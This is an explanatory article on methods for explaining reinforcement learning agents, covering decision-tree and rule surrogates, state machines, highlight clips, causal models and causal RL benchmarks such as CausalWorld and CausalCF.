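During training, a neural network chooses the questions and actions using only the ranges as input, so the same answers always lead to the same next step. This makes the policy equivalent to a decision tree. To write the tree down, the researchers start with the full ranges, look up the network's choice, and follow both possible answers to every question until each branch ends in an action. They can then discard the network, because the tree makes the same choices.

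The resets make training harder. After a real action, the agent again has no information about the state, so the usual Q-learning update, which uses the value of the next state, gives little indication of whether the action was good. Topin and colleagues add a second set of Q-values that depends on the full state. These values are used in the updates but never to choose an action, so the policy remains a tree.

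CUSTARD and VIPER were compared on three small tasks. In one, the agent drives 50 units along a road with three lanes. The first lane gives 10% less reward, and the other two have potholes that each deduct 5 points. A large tree can store where the potholes are and switch lanes to avoid them, but a very small tree can't store that much, so it does best by staying in the first lane, which gives 45 points out of a possible 50. When tree depth was limited, CUSTARD learned to use the first lane where it could not avoid the potholes. VIPER trains its tree to imitate an expert that avoids them, and it scored poorly. The best small tree can therefore be a different policy from the best large one, rather than a rough copy of it.

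CUSTARD always produces a tree, but not necessarily a good one. *Optimal Interpretability-Performance Trade-off of Classification Trees with Black-Box Reinforcement Learning* (2023) tested it on simple classification problems. A version that kept its policy and Q-values in exact tables always found the best tree, but a version that used neural networks instead often settled on worse trees. People would need the method most for large tasks, where tables are impractical and the weaker neural network version would have to be used.

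Trees are also limited in what they can express concisely, because each comparison tests one quantity against a fixed number. A tree would need many comparisons to approximate a rule such as "brake if the height is less than twice the falling speed". A programmatic policy, which is a short program with conditions and formulas, can express it in one line. Some methods learn such formulas directly. Others, such as the early method PIRL, train a network first and then search for a program with similar outputs. That program is a surrogate like VIPER's tree, unless it replaces the network in controlling the agent.

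Programs that play video games usually also need a component that turns the screen into a list of objects. According to *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, recent methods assume that a separate neural network has already done this. People can read how the program uses the list, but not how the network produced it.

### Logic rules from recorded behaviour

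Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, describe trained agents with logic rules. Inductive logic programming searches for general rules that fit a set of examples. The researchers record what an agent does and translate each state into hand-defined facts, such as "a requested shelf is one cell to the north". A program called ILASP then searches for the shortest set of rules that leads from the facts to the action the agent took, but not to any other action.

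One test used a simulated warehouse in which two robots carry requested shelves to a delivery point. In plain words, the rules for one of the robots include:

- Move forward if you are carrying nothing and a requested shelf is at most one cell to the north.
- Turn right if you are carrying a requested shelf and there is a delivery point to the east.
- Move forward if you are carrying a requested shelf and the other robot is anywhere in view to the east.

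The first two rules make sense for the job. The third is harder to understand, because a robot to the east isn't an obvious reason to move forward. The rule may reflect how the robots learned to stay out of each other's way, or it may come from a coincidence in the recordings. The rule learner receives only states and actions, which aren't enough to distinguish these two possibilities.

The rules also reproduced only a minority of the robots' actions, just under 30% by the end of training, up from about 8% at the start. The 30% figure overstates how well the rules match the robots' behavior, because it doesn't count the times when the rules call for an action that the robot doesn't take. The rules for loading a shelf improved much more during training than those for moving and turning. Veronese and colleagues suggest that this is because a robot can combine movements in many ways, for instance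 by making three left turns instead of a right turn.

Rules can also be used to compare agents. The researchers measured how much two sets of rules differ in the actions they recommend in the same situations. In the warehouse, the two robots' rules became more alike during training. In another game, where two agents guard a target against a third, the guards' rules differed from each other almost as much as from their opponent's. The researchers think the guards had divided up the places to cover, which nobody could have seen from the total reward. This is plausible, but the comparison is between sets of rules, so it is only as informative about the agents as the rules are.

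### State machines and abstract states

Some agents need memory because they cannot see everything relevant at once. Their policy is often a recurrent network, which carries a list of numbers from one time step to the next. A decision tree that uses only the current observation cannot describe such a policy.

*Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2018) converts these networks into Moore machines. A Moore machine has a limited number of memory states, each labelled with an action, and a table Δ that gives the next memory state:

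hₜ₊₁ = Δ(hₜ, oₜ)

Here hₜ is the current memory state and oₜ is the observation. For instance, a cleaning robot might have two memory states labelled "keep cleaning" and "drive to the charger". A low battery moves the robot from the first state to the second, where it stays until the battery is full.

The network's memory consists of continuous numbers, so it has no such list of states. The researchers therefore train a small extra network to compress the memory into a few units and restore it. In *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020), each unit can only be −1, 0 or 1, so three units would allow 27 memory states. A second network does the same for observations. The researchers can then list the transitions that occur and merge equivalent states.

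The 2018 work recovered the correct machine in two environments where the researchers knew what it should be. They didn't know the correct machines for six Atari games, but the machines they extracted showed that some policies made little use of their memory. Milani and colleagues point out that merging can combine memory states with different meanings, and that the 2020 work offers a way to merge states while preserving the important decision points. They also note that the original agent acts like the machine but doesn't work that way internally, a limitation shared by all surrogates.

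Other methods group similar states and draw a graph of how the agent moves between the groups. For the lander, the groups might be "high and falling fast", "low and slow" and "landed", with arrows showing how likely each transition is. The survey by Milani and colleagues covers two such methods. Abstract policy graphs work much like the lander example but require features with yes-or-no values. TLdR looks for landmarks, which are conditions the agent must meet on the way to its goal, such as holding a key before it can open a door. These graphs show the course of a plan, which is hard to see in a tree, but leave out what the agent does within each group of states.

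### Selecting the important moments

Researchers can also show people the policy in action. Full recordings are long and mostly uneventful, as with a self-driving car that is stuck in traffic for an hour. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select short clips around important states, where the importance of a state is

I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

This importance score equals VIPER's weight when the agent always takes the action with the highest Q-value. The driving agent's Q-values are (10, 9.8, 9.9) on the empty road, which gives an importance of 0.2, and (4, −6, 1) behind the stopped car, which gives 10, so HIGHLIGHTS would show the second situation.

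The algorithm runs the agent in a simulator and fills the summary with clips. Once the summary is full, it replaces the clip of the least important state whenever the agent reaches a more important one. Amir and Amir tested it on a version of Pac-Man, where it ran 50 games and kept five clips of 40 states each. Every clip included 10 states after the important one so viewers could see what happened next.

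All five clips might show similar narrow escapes from a ghost. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares each new state with the most similar one in the summary and can replace only that one, so a less important but different scene, such as Pac-Man eating a ghost, can stay in. In the researchers' experiments, people who saw highlights were generally better at picking the stronger of two agents than people who saw random clips.

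The importance formula depends heavily on the worst action, even if the agent would never take it. For example, an empty road looks important if one of the car's possible actions is to swerve into a barrier. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) instead uses the gap between the best and second-best actions. With that formula, the two driving situations score 0.1 and 3. But it can underrate situations where two actions are almost equally good and the third is disastrous. With Q-values of (4, 3.9, −6), for instance, the importance is only 0.1.

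Both formulas rely on the agent's own Q-values. Amir and Amir warn that a poorly trained agent may not recognise the states that people would consider important. The summary could then leave out a danger that the agent has not learned about, even though a developer would want to see it.

The clips also come only from situations the agent reaches by itself. Frost, Watkins and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Policies through Counterfactual Trajectories*, give the example of an agent that always starts in the top-left of four rooms and heads straight for its goal. No selection of clips can show what it would do in the top-right room, because it never goes there. Their method interrupts the agent, uses a separate exploration policy to move it elsewhere, and then lets it continue. This produces more varied clips, although results with users were mixed.

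Viewers of clips have to work out for themselves what the agent is doing and why. In the 2022 work, Pac-Man agents earned 1 point for each ordinary pill and between 20 and 160 for each ghost. An agent trained on these rewards still concentrated on the pills. Viewers could see this in a clip, but might wrongly conclude that pills were worth the most. The researchers therefore combined the clips with reward decomposition. *From Actions to Words* (2025) summarises policies in text, and its user study uses HIGHLIGHTS clips for comparison.

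### Measuring one behaviour

A developer may already know which pattern is the problem, such as a car that drives too close to others. Rachum and colleagues propose to define the pattern first and then ask for an explanation of it. A behaviour measure is any function m that takes a policy and returns a number:

m: Π → ℝ

Here Π is the set of all policies and ℝ is the set of real numbers. A larger number means the policy shows the behaviour more strongly.

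A measure of tailgating, for example, is the average probability that the agent does not slow down, taken across situations where its car is close behind another. If it slows down with probabilities of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 in three such situations, the measure is (0.1 + 0.4 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.4.

The situations are fixed in advance, so researchers can compute the number without running the agent. They can also calculate how a small change in any of the network's parameters would raise or lower it. This matters for explanation because training changes those parameters, so researchers could look for the experiences that pushed the number up.

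To demonstrate the idea, Rachum and colleagues built HighJax, a version of the driving simulator HighwayEnv rewritten to make such calculations possible. The agent drives on a four-lane highway with fifty other vehicles ahead. At each step it can change lanes to the left or right, speed up, slow down or do nothing. It gains up to 0.4 points per step for speed and up to 0.1 for keeping to the right, and loses 1 point for a collision.

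In the training run the researchers describe, the agent first learned to avoid collisions by slowing down and keeping to the right lane. Its survival rate rose from 0.04 to 0.85 over the first 4 million steps. Then it began to drive faster and crashed more often. The researchers attribute this to the reward, in which the extra points for speed outweighed the losses from additional crashes.

To measure the change, they picked six situations in which the agent crashed two steps after steering left, steering right or speeding up, with two situations for each action. Their collision measure is the average probability that a policy takes the action that led to the crash in these situations, and they tracked it throughout training.

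The measure shows how strong the behaviour is, but not why the agent behaves this way. The paper formulates this problem without implementing a method to solve it, but describes how researchers could adapt three existing ones:

- Data attribution would score each training experience by whether it pushed the measure up or down.
- Shapley values would divide the measure among the agent's inputs, in place of the expected return.
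- COUNTERPOL, which looks for the smallest change to a policy that reaches a chosen return, would look for the smallest change that reaches a chosen level of the behaviour.

Choosing the situations is difficult. Rachum and colleagues give overtaking as an example. One policy changes lanes 20 metres behind the other car, and another waits until 10 metres. A measure that tests only the 20-metre distance could wrongly suggest that the second policy doesn't overtake. Policies may also act strangely in situations they never enter on their own. An agent that always keeps its distance might choose badly in all six collision situations and get a high score, although it never crashes on the road.

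## What does a causal model add to an explanation?

Trees and rules show which action an agent takes in each state, but not what that action leads to or what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. Answering those questions requires a causal model. Causal reasoning can also help distinguish features the agent relies on from those that merely correlate with them.

### Seeing, intervening and imagining

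A structural causal model is a graph of causes and effects with an equation for each variable:

Xᵢ = fᵢ(PAᵢ, Uᵢ)

PAᵢ stands for the parents of Xᵢ, its direct causes in the graph, and Uᵢ stands for outside influences that the model does not explain.

A simplified version of Pong could have the ball equally often in the upper and the lower half of the screen. The opponent's paddle follows the ball and is in the same half 95% of the time. In the paddle's equation, the ball's position is the parent and U is the occasional delay. While the ball flies towards the agent, the graph has no arrow from the opponent's paddle to the ball.

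*A Survey on Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Zeng, Cai and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three levels of causal question: association (seeing), intervention (doing) and counterfactual (imagining).

| Level | Question about the game | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing | The opponent's paddle is in the upper half. How likely is it that the ball is there too? | 95% |
| Intervening | Somebody holds the paddle in the upper half. How likely is it that the ball is there too? | 50% |
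| Imagining | In this rally, the ball and the paddle were both low, and the agent returned the ball. Would it have done so if the paddle had been high? | It depends on what the agent tracks |

An intervention replaces the paddle's equation with a fixed value, written do(paddle = upper). This removes the arrow from the ball to the paddle, so the paddle's position no longer carries information about the ball.

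The counterfactual concerns one particular rally. *Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Deng, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) describes how to calculate it with two copies of the model, one for what happened and one for the imagined case. The copies share outside influences, so the ball stays low in both. Only the opponent's paddle and whatever depends on it change. An agent that tracks the ball still moves down and returns it, while one that tracks the opponent's paddle moves up and misses.

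In ordinary play, these two agents look almost the same. Both usually move up when the ball is high, so a record of their games shows a strong correlation between the ball's position and the action. But "because the ball was high" would wrongly explain why the agent that tracks the paddle moved up. Holding the paddle in the upper half quickly reveals the difference, because the agent that tracks it then misses about half the balls, while the other plays as before.

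### From an action to its reward

Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, introduced the action influence model, a structural causal model in which every arrow belongs to one of the agent's actions. Their main example is StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players gather resources, construct buildings and train armies. They used a reduced version with nine state variables and four actions. The method has three steps:

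1. **People draw the graph.** For example, the number of supply depots and the number of barracks both affect the size of the army, but only when the agent trains new units. A larger army destroys more enemy units and buildings, which brings reward.
2. **The computer fits the equations during training.** It stores the agent's experience as records of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. Each record updates only the equations that belong to its action. Any standard regression method will do.
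3. **The answer follows the arrows from the action to the reward.** For building a supply depot, the chain runs from supply depots to army size to destroyed units and buildings. A long chain could overwhelm the user, so the method keeps only its first and last links.

Suppose an agent with 12 workers, 2 barracks and 1 supply depot builds a supply depot, and a user asks why it didn't build barracks. The method uses the fitted equations to work out that barracks would be the best choice if there were 3 supply depots and everything else were unchanged. It then compares the two cases and keeps only the difference, 1 depot against 3. A template turns this into a sentence saying that building a supply depot is more desirable because the agent needs more of them, and its goal is to destroy more units and buildings.

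The 3 in this example comes from the model. The method doesn't put the agent in a state with three depots to see whether it builds barracks.

### What the evaluation measured

Madumal and colleagues first tested whether the fitted equations could predict the agent's next action. For each equation, they compared the predicted value of a variable with its actual value. They then predicted the action whose equation gave the largest difference, reasoning that a good agent takes the action with the most impact. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions for three ways of fitting the equations.

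| Task | State variables | Actions | Linear regression | Decision tree | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 4 | 2 | 83.8 | 81.6 | 86.0 |
| Mountain car | 3 | 3 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 69.6 |
| Taxi | 4 | 6 | 68.2 | 74.2 | 67.9 |
| Lunar Lander | 8 | 4 | 68.4 | 63.7 | 72.1 |
| Bipedal walker | 14 | 4 | 56.9 | 56.4 | 56.7 |
| StarCraft II (reduced) | 9 | 4 | 94.7 | 91.8 | 91.4 |

The first five are standard Gym tasks. Random guessing would score 50% in cart-pole and 25% in Lunar Lander, so the equations contain some information about the agent. But the table has no comparison with a simple rule, such as always predicting the most common action. The scores also depend on the assumption about impact, so a low score could mean either that the equations are poor or that the agent doesn't choose actions as assumed. The walker's score is low because its actions are continuous and the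 model handles only a finite set.

For the user study, the researchers recruited 120 people in the US through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a site for paid online tasks, and divided them evenly into four groups. Everyone watched five 15-second clips of the StarCraft II agent. One group got no explanations, and another got "relevant variable" explanations, which state only that an action is likely to increase some variable. The other two groups could ask "why" and "why not" questions and got causal explanations, one group in the standard form and the other in a more detailed form that included lower-level actions.

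Participants then watched eight new clips and predicted what the agent would do next. They scored 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong one.

| Explanation | Mean score out of 16 |
|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 |
| Relevant variable | 8.97 |
| None | 8.53 |

Participants predicted significantly better with the standard causal explanations than with no explanation (p = 0.006) or with relevant-variable explanations (p = 0.034). Results with the detailed causal version did not differ significantly from either of those two conditions. If "I don't know" counts as 0, participants averaged about 5.5 correct predictions out of 8 with causal explanations and 4.2 with no explanation, which is a moderate gain. They did slightly worse on the four of the eight clips that they could predict only by combining chains from different explanations.

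Participants also rated the causal explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variable ones, but did not report significantly better understanding. Trust did not differ significantly between the groups on any of the four scales (confidence, predictability, reliability and safety). Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction to develop, or that their agent "is simply not a trustworthy Starcraft II player". If the agent was unreliable, a good explanation should not have raised trust in it.

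The prediction scores do not separate what participants learned about the agent from what they learned about the game. Most had little experience of StarCraft II, with an average self-rating of 2.02 out of 5, and the causal graph contains rules of the game, such as what an army requires. Some of the gain could therefore come from learning about the game, which makes any sensible player easier to predict. Participants' scores did not correlate with their experience of StarCraft II, which is some evidence against this explanation, but the study used a reduced version of the game, where experience of the standard one may have helped less.

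*Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), a later paper by the same team, studied how people themselves explain an agent's behaviour. Thirty participants wrote 240 explanations of a StarCraft II agent's behaviour, and most referred to a future action that the current one makes possible. Psychologists call this pattern, in which A enables B and B causes C, an "opportunity chain". For instance, a storm leaves water on the road, which enables ice to form, and the ice causes an accident.

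The new method adds the expected future action to the explanation. A recurrent neural network learns which actions enable which later ones, and a decision tree represents the agent's policy. In a study with 90 people and three scenarios (a battle, a search and rescue task, and a joint building task), this combination outperformed two baseline explanations.

### Learning the graph instead of drawing it

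Saulières names the need for a hand-drawn graph as the main shortcoming of action influence models. Someone has to know how the environment works before the method can explain anything, and an error in the graph carries over into every answer.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning via a Causal World Model* (Yu, Ruan and Xing, 2023) learns the graph from records of the agent's experience. For each current variable and each variable at the next step, a statistical test checks whether the first still helps to predict the second when all other current variables are known. If so, the method draws an arrow from the first to the second. Arrows can only run forwards in time, which settles their direction. Without this constraint, causal discovery often cannot determine which way an arrow points, because several graphs can fit the same data. If a hidden cause outside the data affects two variables,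 the method may still draw an arrow between them when neither affects the other.

Neural networks then fit the equations, giving each parent variable a weight that depends on the action. Dropping the parents with low weights produces a separate graph for each action. This also works for continuous actions, such as how far to open a throttle. To explain an action, the method simulates the next few steps and highlights every path that leads to a reward.

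Yu and colleagues tested the result in several ways:

- **Lunar Lander with continuous throttles.** From 150,000 recorded steps of a trained agent, the method produced a chain in which firing the engines first changes the craft's speed and rate of turn, and through them its distance from the pad and its angle.
- **Build-Marine, a StarCraft II mini-game.** The player trains as many marines as possible in 15 minutes. The researchers reduced hundreds of variables to six, and the graph recovered rules such as that barracks require a supply depot.
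- **A purpose-built environment with misleading correlations.** The researchers knew the true graph here, and the method identified 99.3% of the dependencies correctly. Learning a separate graph for each action from the start gave 97.0%, and using the networks' weights without the statistical test gave 90.0%.

The method also missed causal links in the game tasks. In Build-Marine, it found no arrow from the number of workers to money, although more workers bring in more money. Yu and colleagues conclude that the agent had not tried building workers often enough for the connection to show. In Lunar Lander, the graph contained no cause for the craft coming to rest, again for lack of evidence. They infer that coming to rest is not important to the agent. That does not follow, because an agent could be trained to value an outcome even if its recordings vary too little to reveal what causes that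 outcome.

More recent work has focused on the computation required and on larger games. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents a method that learns a structural causal model alongside the policy, and reports that the method's explanations vary 82% less than randomly assigned importance scores. This comparison is weak because random scores vary by design.

Zhang, Papenhausen and Mueller (2026) argue in *CausalXRL* that action influence models poorly suit games in which a player commands many units at once. An arrow from attacking units to the enemy's base, for example, shows only what attacking units always do. Their method works with quantities that experts choose, such as the number of units of each type. For every pair of quantities, it fits a model that predicts how much one changes from step to step, given the other and all the rest. It then calculates the effect of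 raising the supposed cause, and draws an arrow if at least 97.5% of the estimated effects have the same sign. This deliberately cautious rule misses causes that help in some situations and harm in others.

In MicroRTS, a small strategy game, one explanation linked blue barracks to more blue ranged units, and more blue ranged units to fewer red heavy units. A few steps later, a ranged unit from a new barracks destroyed a red heavy unit. Zhang and colleagues also tested how well the graphs predict a trained agent's actions in four environments. Accuracy was 91.4% in cart-pole, 88.7% in Lunar Lander, 90.2% in PongDuel (a two-player Pong) and 86.0% in a reduced MicroRTS. An ordinary decision tree was more accurate in cart-pole (94.1%) but 2 to 6 percentage points less accurate in the other three. However, the test covered only situations in which the method had found a cause for the action.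 Learning a graph took at most half a second, compared with up to 23 seconds for a standard causal discovery algorithm.

Eight experienced strategy game players also answered questions about what would happen next in MicroRTS. They got 8 out of 8 right with the causal graphs, and 4 out of 8 when they instead had Shapley-based importance scores and could look back at earlier states. The researchers treat these results as only suggestive. The players' trust ratings for the graphs averaged above 4 out of 5, but they did not rate their trust in the alternative, so this result does not overturn the earlier finding on trust.

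### When an agent relies on the wrong feature

Causal confusion occurs when an agent relies on a feature that accompanies success but doesn't cause it. Gajcin and Dusparic (2022), in *ReCCoVER*, give the example of a medical system that decides who needs urgent care. Arm pain often accompanies a heart attack, so the system might learn to treat arm pain as the reason for urgency and send a patient with a minor arm injury to emergency care. Removing arm pain from the data wouldn't solve this, because it matters for treating the injury, and the features an agent should use can differ from one state to the next.

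ReCCoVER searches for such errors before anyone puts the agent to use:

1. It selects critical states, in which the agent expects a higher return than in any state it could reach with its next action. These are often moments just before a large reward.
2. It trains an additional network with randomly chosen features hidden in each episode. The network learns a separate policy for each set of visible features.
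3. It intervenes on each critical state by setting one feature to a new value, which breaks the feature's correlation with its causes. It keeps only changes that lead to unusual states. With the researchers' settings, this means states that the agent had met at most once in the recorded games.
4. It runs the original agent and the additional policies from each changed state. If the original does far worse than a policy that ignores some feature, ReCCoVER reports causal confusion.

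The comparison in the last step is necessary because an intervention can make a task impossible, for example by moving the goal out of reach. Every policy then fails, so ReCCoVER doesn't attribute the failure to the original agent.

Gajcin and Dusparic tried this on two small grid tasks with agents they had deliberately confused. In a taxi task, they added a description of the passenger that usually matched the destination, and scrambled the destination during training so that the agent would rely on the description. ReCCoVER detected confusion in 4 of 16 critical states, all at passenger drop-off. In a traffic task, the agent had learned to follow the car ahead and ignore the traffic light. ReCCoVER detected this fault when the car ahead ran a red light, the one situation where it mattered. After the researchers retrained the agents to use the features ReCCoVER suggested in the problem states,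 it detected no confusion in either task.

These results show that the procedure can find a fault its designers planted. Finding an unknown fault would be harder, because the researchers chose by hand which sets of features to test, four in the taxi task and three in the traffic task. Testing every possible set would quickly become impractical, as it does for Shapley values. A person also has to inspect the reported cases and decide which states need different features.

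In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) trained agents that turn the screen into a list of objects, calculate relations such as distances, and then choose an action with a decision tree. The tree for Pong relied on an unplanned shortcut. It compared the heights of the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The game's built-in opponent moves its paddle to follow the ball, so the heights of the two are closely correlated (0.996). The ball also flickers, which makes the paddle the more reliable guide.

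To test whether ordinary deep RL agents had the same habit, the researchers made the opponent's paddle invisible while it continued to play. Both kinds of agent fell to the level of random play. The deep agents' importance maps had not revealed this dependence on the opponent's paddle. They highlighted the ball and both paddles, which is consistent with sensible play, but a map cannot show that the agent uses one object as a stand-in for another.

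A missing paddle also makes the screen unfamiliar, which could confuse an agent for other reasons. A second change avoids this problem by keeping the paddle visible but still while the ball approaches the agent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) report in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* that altering the opponent's behaviour also lowers performance. An earlier study, *Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021), found a similar weakness in agents trained against an opponent that always tracked the ball. They did no better than random against people or an opponent that tracked the ball only part of the time. Together, these results make a strong case that the agents relied on the opponent's paddle.

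The readable agent was also easy to correct. Delfosse and colleagues removed the opponent from its list of objects and retrained it, and it could then play whether the opponent was visible or hidden.

Blüml and colleagues extended this kind of test to other Atari games, mostly with changes that make the game easier. In Freeway, for example, a chicken has to cross a road, and the altered version stops all the cars. About 130 people each practised one of 15 games, then played its original and altered versions. They scored higher on the altered version in 13 games and lower in 2. The deep RL agents lost much of their performance in most of the games. IMPALA, the most robust agent, lost more than half of its performance in 10 games.

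Blüml and colleagues conclude that the agents consistently learn shortcuts. The drops show that the agents depend on something the changes removed, but usually don't show what. An agent may have learned a specific shortcut, as in Pong, or may react badly to anything new. The Pong result is more convincing because the researchers already had a particular feature to test.

### A model of the game or of the agent?

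A basic objection to causal explanations of this kind is that they show how actions affect the environment but not how the agent chooses them. Pong also illustrates this. An action influence model of the game would link moving up to the position of the agent's paddle, the paddle and the ball to a successful return, and the return to the score. If a user asked why the agent moved up, the answer would be that this brings its paddle level with the ball and helps it win the point. That is true of the game, but the answer would be the same whether the agent tracks the ball or the opponent.

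Madumal and colleagues intend their explanations to draw on "how actions influence the environment". That is enough for some purposes, such as telling a user what a supply depot is good for. People often explain each other's actions by their goals without knowing anything about neurons. But these explanations assume that the agent acts for the sake of the reward at the end of the causal chain. If an agent builds depots out of a habit left over from training, the method will still give that reward as the reason.

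Yu and colleagues argue that their explanations are more faithful because the same causal model can help to train the agent. In Build-Marine, the policy learned from games that the model simulated. If the model has no arrow from workers to money, the agent could not learn from those games that workers bring in money, so the missing arrow helps explain why the agent neglects them. This connects the graph to the agent's training, but the policy is still a separate neural network that does not use the graph when it acts. Their Lunar Lander model lacks even this connection, because they fitted it to an agent that was already trained.

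Another response is to include the agent's choice in the model. The decision tree in the distal explanations does this, as do the arrows from state variables to actions in the CausalXRL tests. Both describe the policy, but they are learned from recorded play, so a fitted model could easily have an arrow from the ball to the action when the agent actually tracks the paddle.

Changing the agent's inputs directly, as ReCCoVER and the Pong experiments do, gives firmer evidence because it tests how the network itself responds. This can establish that the opponent's paddle affects the action, but finding the steps by which the network gets from the paddle's position to a move would require interventions on the activity inside the network. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this limit in CausalXRL, describing its graphs as surrogates for the policy's behaviour that do not recover the agent's "internal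 reasoning or neural computations".

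## How is causal reinforcement learning tested?

Causal reinforcement learning uses or learns cause-and-effect structure. Most researchers in the field want agents that learn faster or keep working when something changes, and aren't trying to explain an agent. They therefore measure how much reward an agent collects, how quickly it learns, and how well it performs after its environment changes. They often mention explanation as a likely benefit but seldom test it.

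Deng and colleagues' survey lists seven causal methods under explainability, but three of them mainly deal with credit assignment, among several agents or over time, rather than explanation. Researchers tested four of the seven at least partly on toy problems.

### Why a robust agent can remain unexplained

*Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a December 2025 survey that includes its own tests, shows the difference between robustness and explanation with an experiment in cart-pole. The agent normally receives four numbers describing the cart and the pole. The researchers added eight numbers that revealed the best action during training but became random noise afterwards. An agent that received all 12 scored 416 points while the added numbers were informative and 15 once they became noise. CausalPPO, an agent that received only the original four, scored 500 in both conditions.

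CausalPPO's score shows that it can do without the hints. It doesn't show how the agent uses the pole's angle and the cart's speed to choose between pushing left and right, because a neural network still makes that choice. The other agent is fragile, but it could still be explained well by showing that it follows the hints. Similarly, before researchers corrected the Pong agent, they could see in its decision tree that it tracked its opponent's paddle.

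Robustness therefore concerns only what the agent does. An explanation's quality also depends on whether it describes the agent accurately and whether people can use it, which a reward score doesn't measure.

### A robot in an adjustable world

The best-known test environment for causal RL is *CausalWorld* (Ahmed, Träuble and colleagues, 2020), a simulation of a three-fingered robot called TriFinger. The robot has to move blocks into a goal shape. The easiest task is to push one block to a marked place, and the hardest involve building complicated structures. The score is the share of the goal's volume that the blocks fill, from 0 to 1.

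Experimenters can change gravity, friction, colours, the masses of the robot's parts, and the size, mass and starting position of each block, either one at a time or together. Each variable has a range A, meant for training, and a separate range B, meant for testing beyond it. For example, block sides measure 5.5 to 7.5 cm in range A and 7.5 to 9.5 cm in range B, while block masses are 15 to 45 grams in range A and 45 to 100 grams in range B.

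The 12 test protocols, P0 to P11, differ in which variables change at the start of each episode and what range the new values come from. "Pose" means position and orientation.

| What changes | Range A | Range B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | P0 | – |
| Block mass | P1 | P2 |
| Block size | P3 | – |
| Block's starting pose | P4 | – |
| Goal pose | P5 | – |
| Starting pose and goal pose | – | P6 |
| Starting pose, goal pose and mass | P7 | P8 |
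| Starting pose, goal pose, mass and floor friction | – | P9 |
| All variables | P10 | P11 |

An agent plays 200 episodes under each protocol, and its result is the average score at the final time step.

Ahmed and colleagues trained 180 agents on four tasks with three standard RL algorithms. Some agents always trained on the same set-up, some got a new goal pose from range A in every episode, and others trained with every variable changing within range A. The agents could learn the three single-block tasks, but none learned to stack two blocks. At best, they pushed the lower block into place.

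In the pushing task, agents trained on a single set-up could handle new starting poses from range A. The researchers think this is because the agents had already moved the block around a lot while exploring. The same agents did poorly when the goal moved, even within range A, but agents trained with moving goals handled this well. Agents trained with everything varying learned almost nothing, in some cases even after 100 million time steps. They may have needed more training, or there may be no single strategy that works for all masses and frictions when the agent doesn't know their values.

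The protocols make it hard to tell which change beyond the training range causes a failure. Mass is the only variable they move into range B by itself. Goals from range B always come with starting poses from range B. Blocks larger than those in range A appear only in P11, where everything else changes too, so an agent's score doesn't show whether block size caused a failure there.

Wang (2024), in *Exploring CausalWorld*, tested size, goal and weight separately, extending their training ranges by about 67%, 13% and 21%. The study compared ways of building on simpler tasks, such as starting from a policy that could already push a standard block. When weight varied, this head start hardly improved learning compared with training from scratch, but the agent did better in tests both inside and outside the training range. Learning speed is therefore not a reliable guide to robustness. The agents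 worked from a list of 56 numbers because every attempt to learn from camera images failed.

### CausalCF, a worked case

A robot that handles blocks of different weights might benefit from finding out how heavy a block is. *Causal Curiosity* (Sontakke, Mehrjou and colleagues, 2020) trains agents to carry out experiments that reveal such properties, without telling them what to look for. When a robot lifts a block, only mass determines whether the block leaves the ground, whereas the result of a push also depends on size and friction.

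The agent tries the same sequence of actions in many versions of the environment and earns a high reward when the outcomes fall neatly into two groups:

reward = −L(O | M)

Here O is the set of recorded outcomes, M is a model that sorts them into two groups, and L is the length of the shortest description of the outcomes given that model. Outcomes that depend on one cause are easier to describe than outcomes that depend on several. The agent learns one bit about the environment from each experiment, such as heavy or light. It then searches within each group for another cause. The number of groups can double with each additional cause, and Deng and colleagues list this exponential growth among the obstacles to using causal RL in complex environments.

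Sontakke and colleagues report that their agents learned these experiments with about 2.5 times less data than conventional supervised planners. The agents learned to lift blocks to sort them by weight, but the digit has no label, so a person has to watch the lifting to work out what the digit stands for.

He, Gajcin and Dusparic (2023), in *Causal Counterfactuals for Improving the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning*, add counterfactual predictions to this approach. Their method, CausalCF, has two training phases:

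1. **Counterfactual training.** An agent that can already do the task acts for 30 time steps. The researchers then change the goal, and a neural network uses the recording to predict the next 29 steps in the changed situation. They run the agent there to obtain the correct answer, and train the network to reduce its error. The network's last layer supplies a list of numbers called the causal representation.
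2. **Agent training.** A new agent learns the task with these numbers added to everything it observes. The goal pose changes in every episode.

In the full version, the agent trains for 1.5 million time steps and then returns to counterfactual training every 500,000 steps to update the representation. The whole process takes 7 million steps, or about 22 hours.

He et al. compared four agents on the pushing task. An ordinary agent trained with a fixed goal scored above 0.9 in training, while one trained with moving goals reached only about 0.8. The two CausalCF agents, one with updates and one without, also trained with moving goals but matched the fixed-goal agent. The researchers then tested all four on the 12 protocols, with 200 episodes for each. The full version of CausalCF matched or beat the others in 10 of the 12. All four agents did better in range A than in range B, and all struggled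 when the block's starting pose changed.

The researchers also trained a new agent to pick up blocks, using the representation learned from pushing. In training, this agent scored above 0.9, compared with about 0.8 for an agent without the representation. It did as well as or better than that agent in 8 of the 12 protocols.

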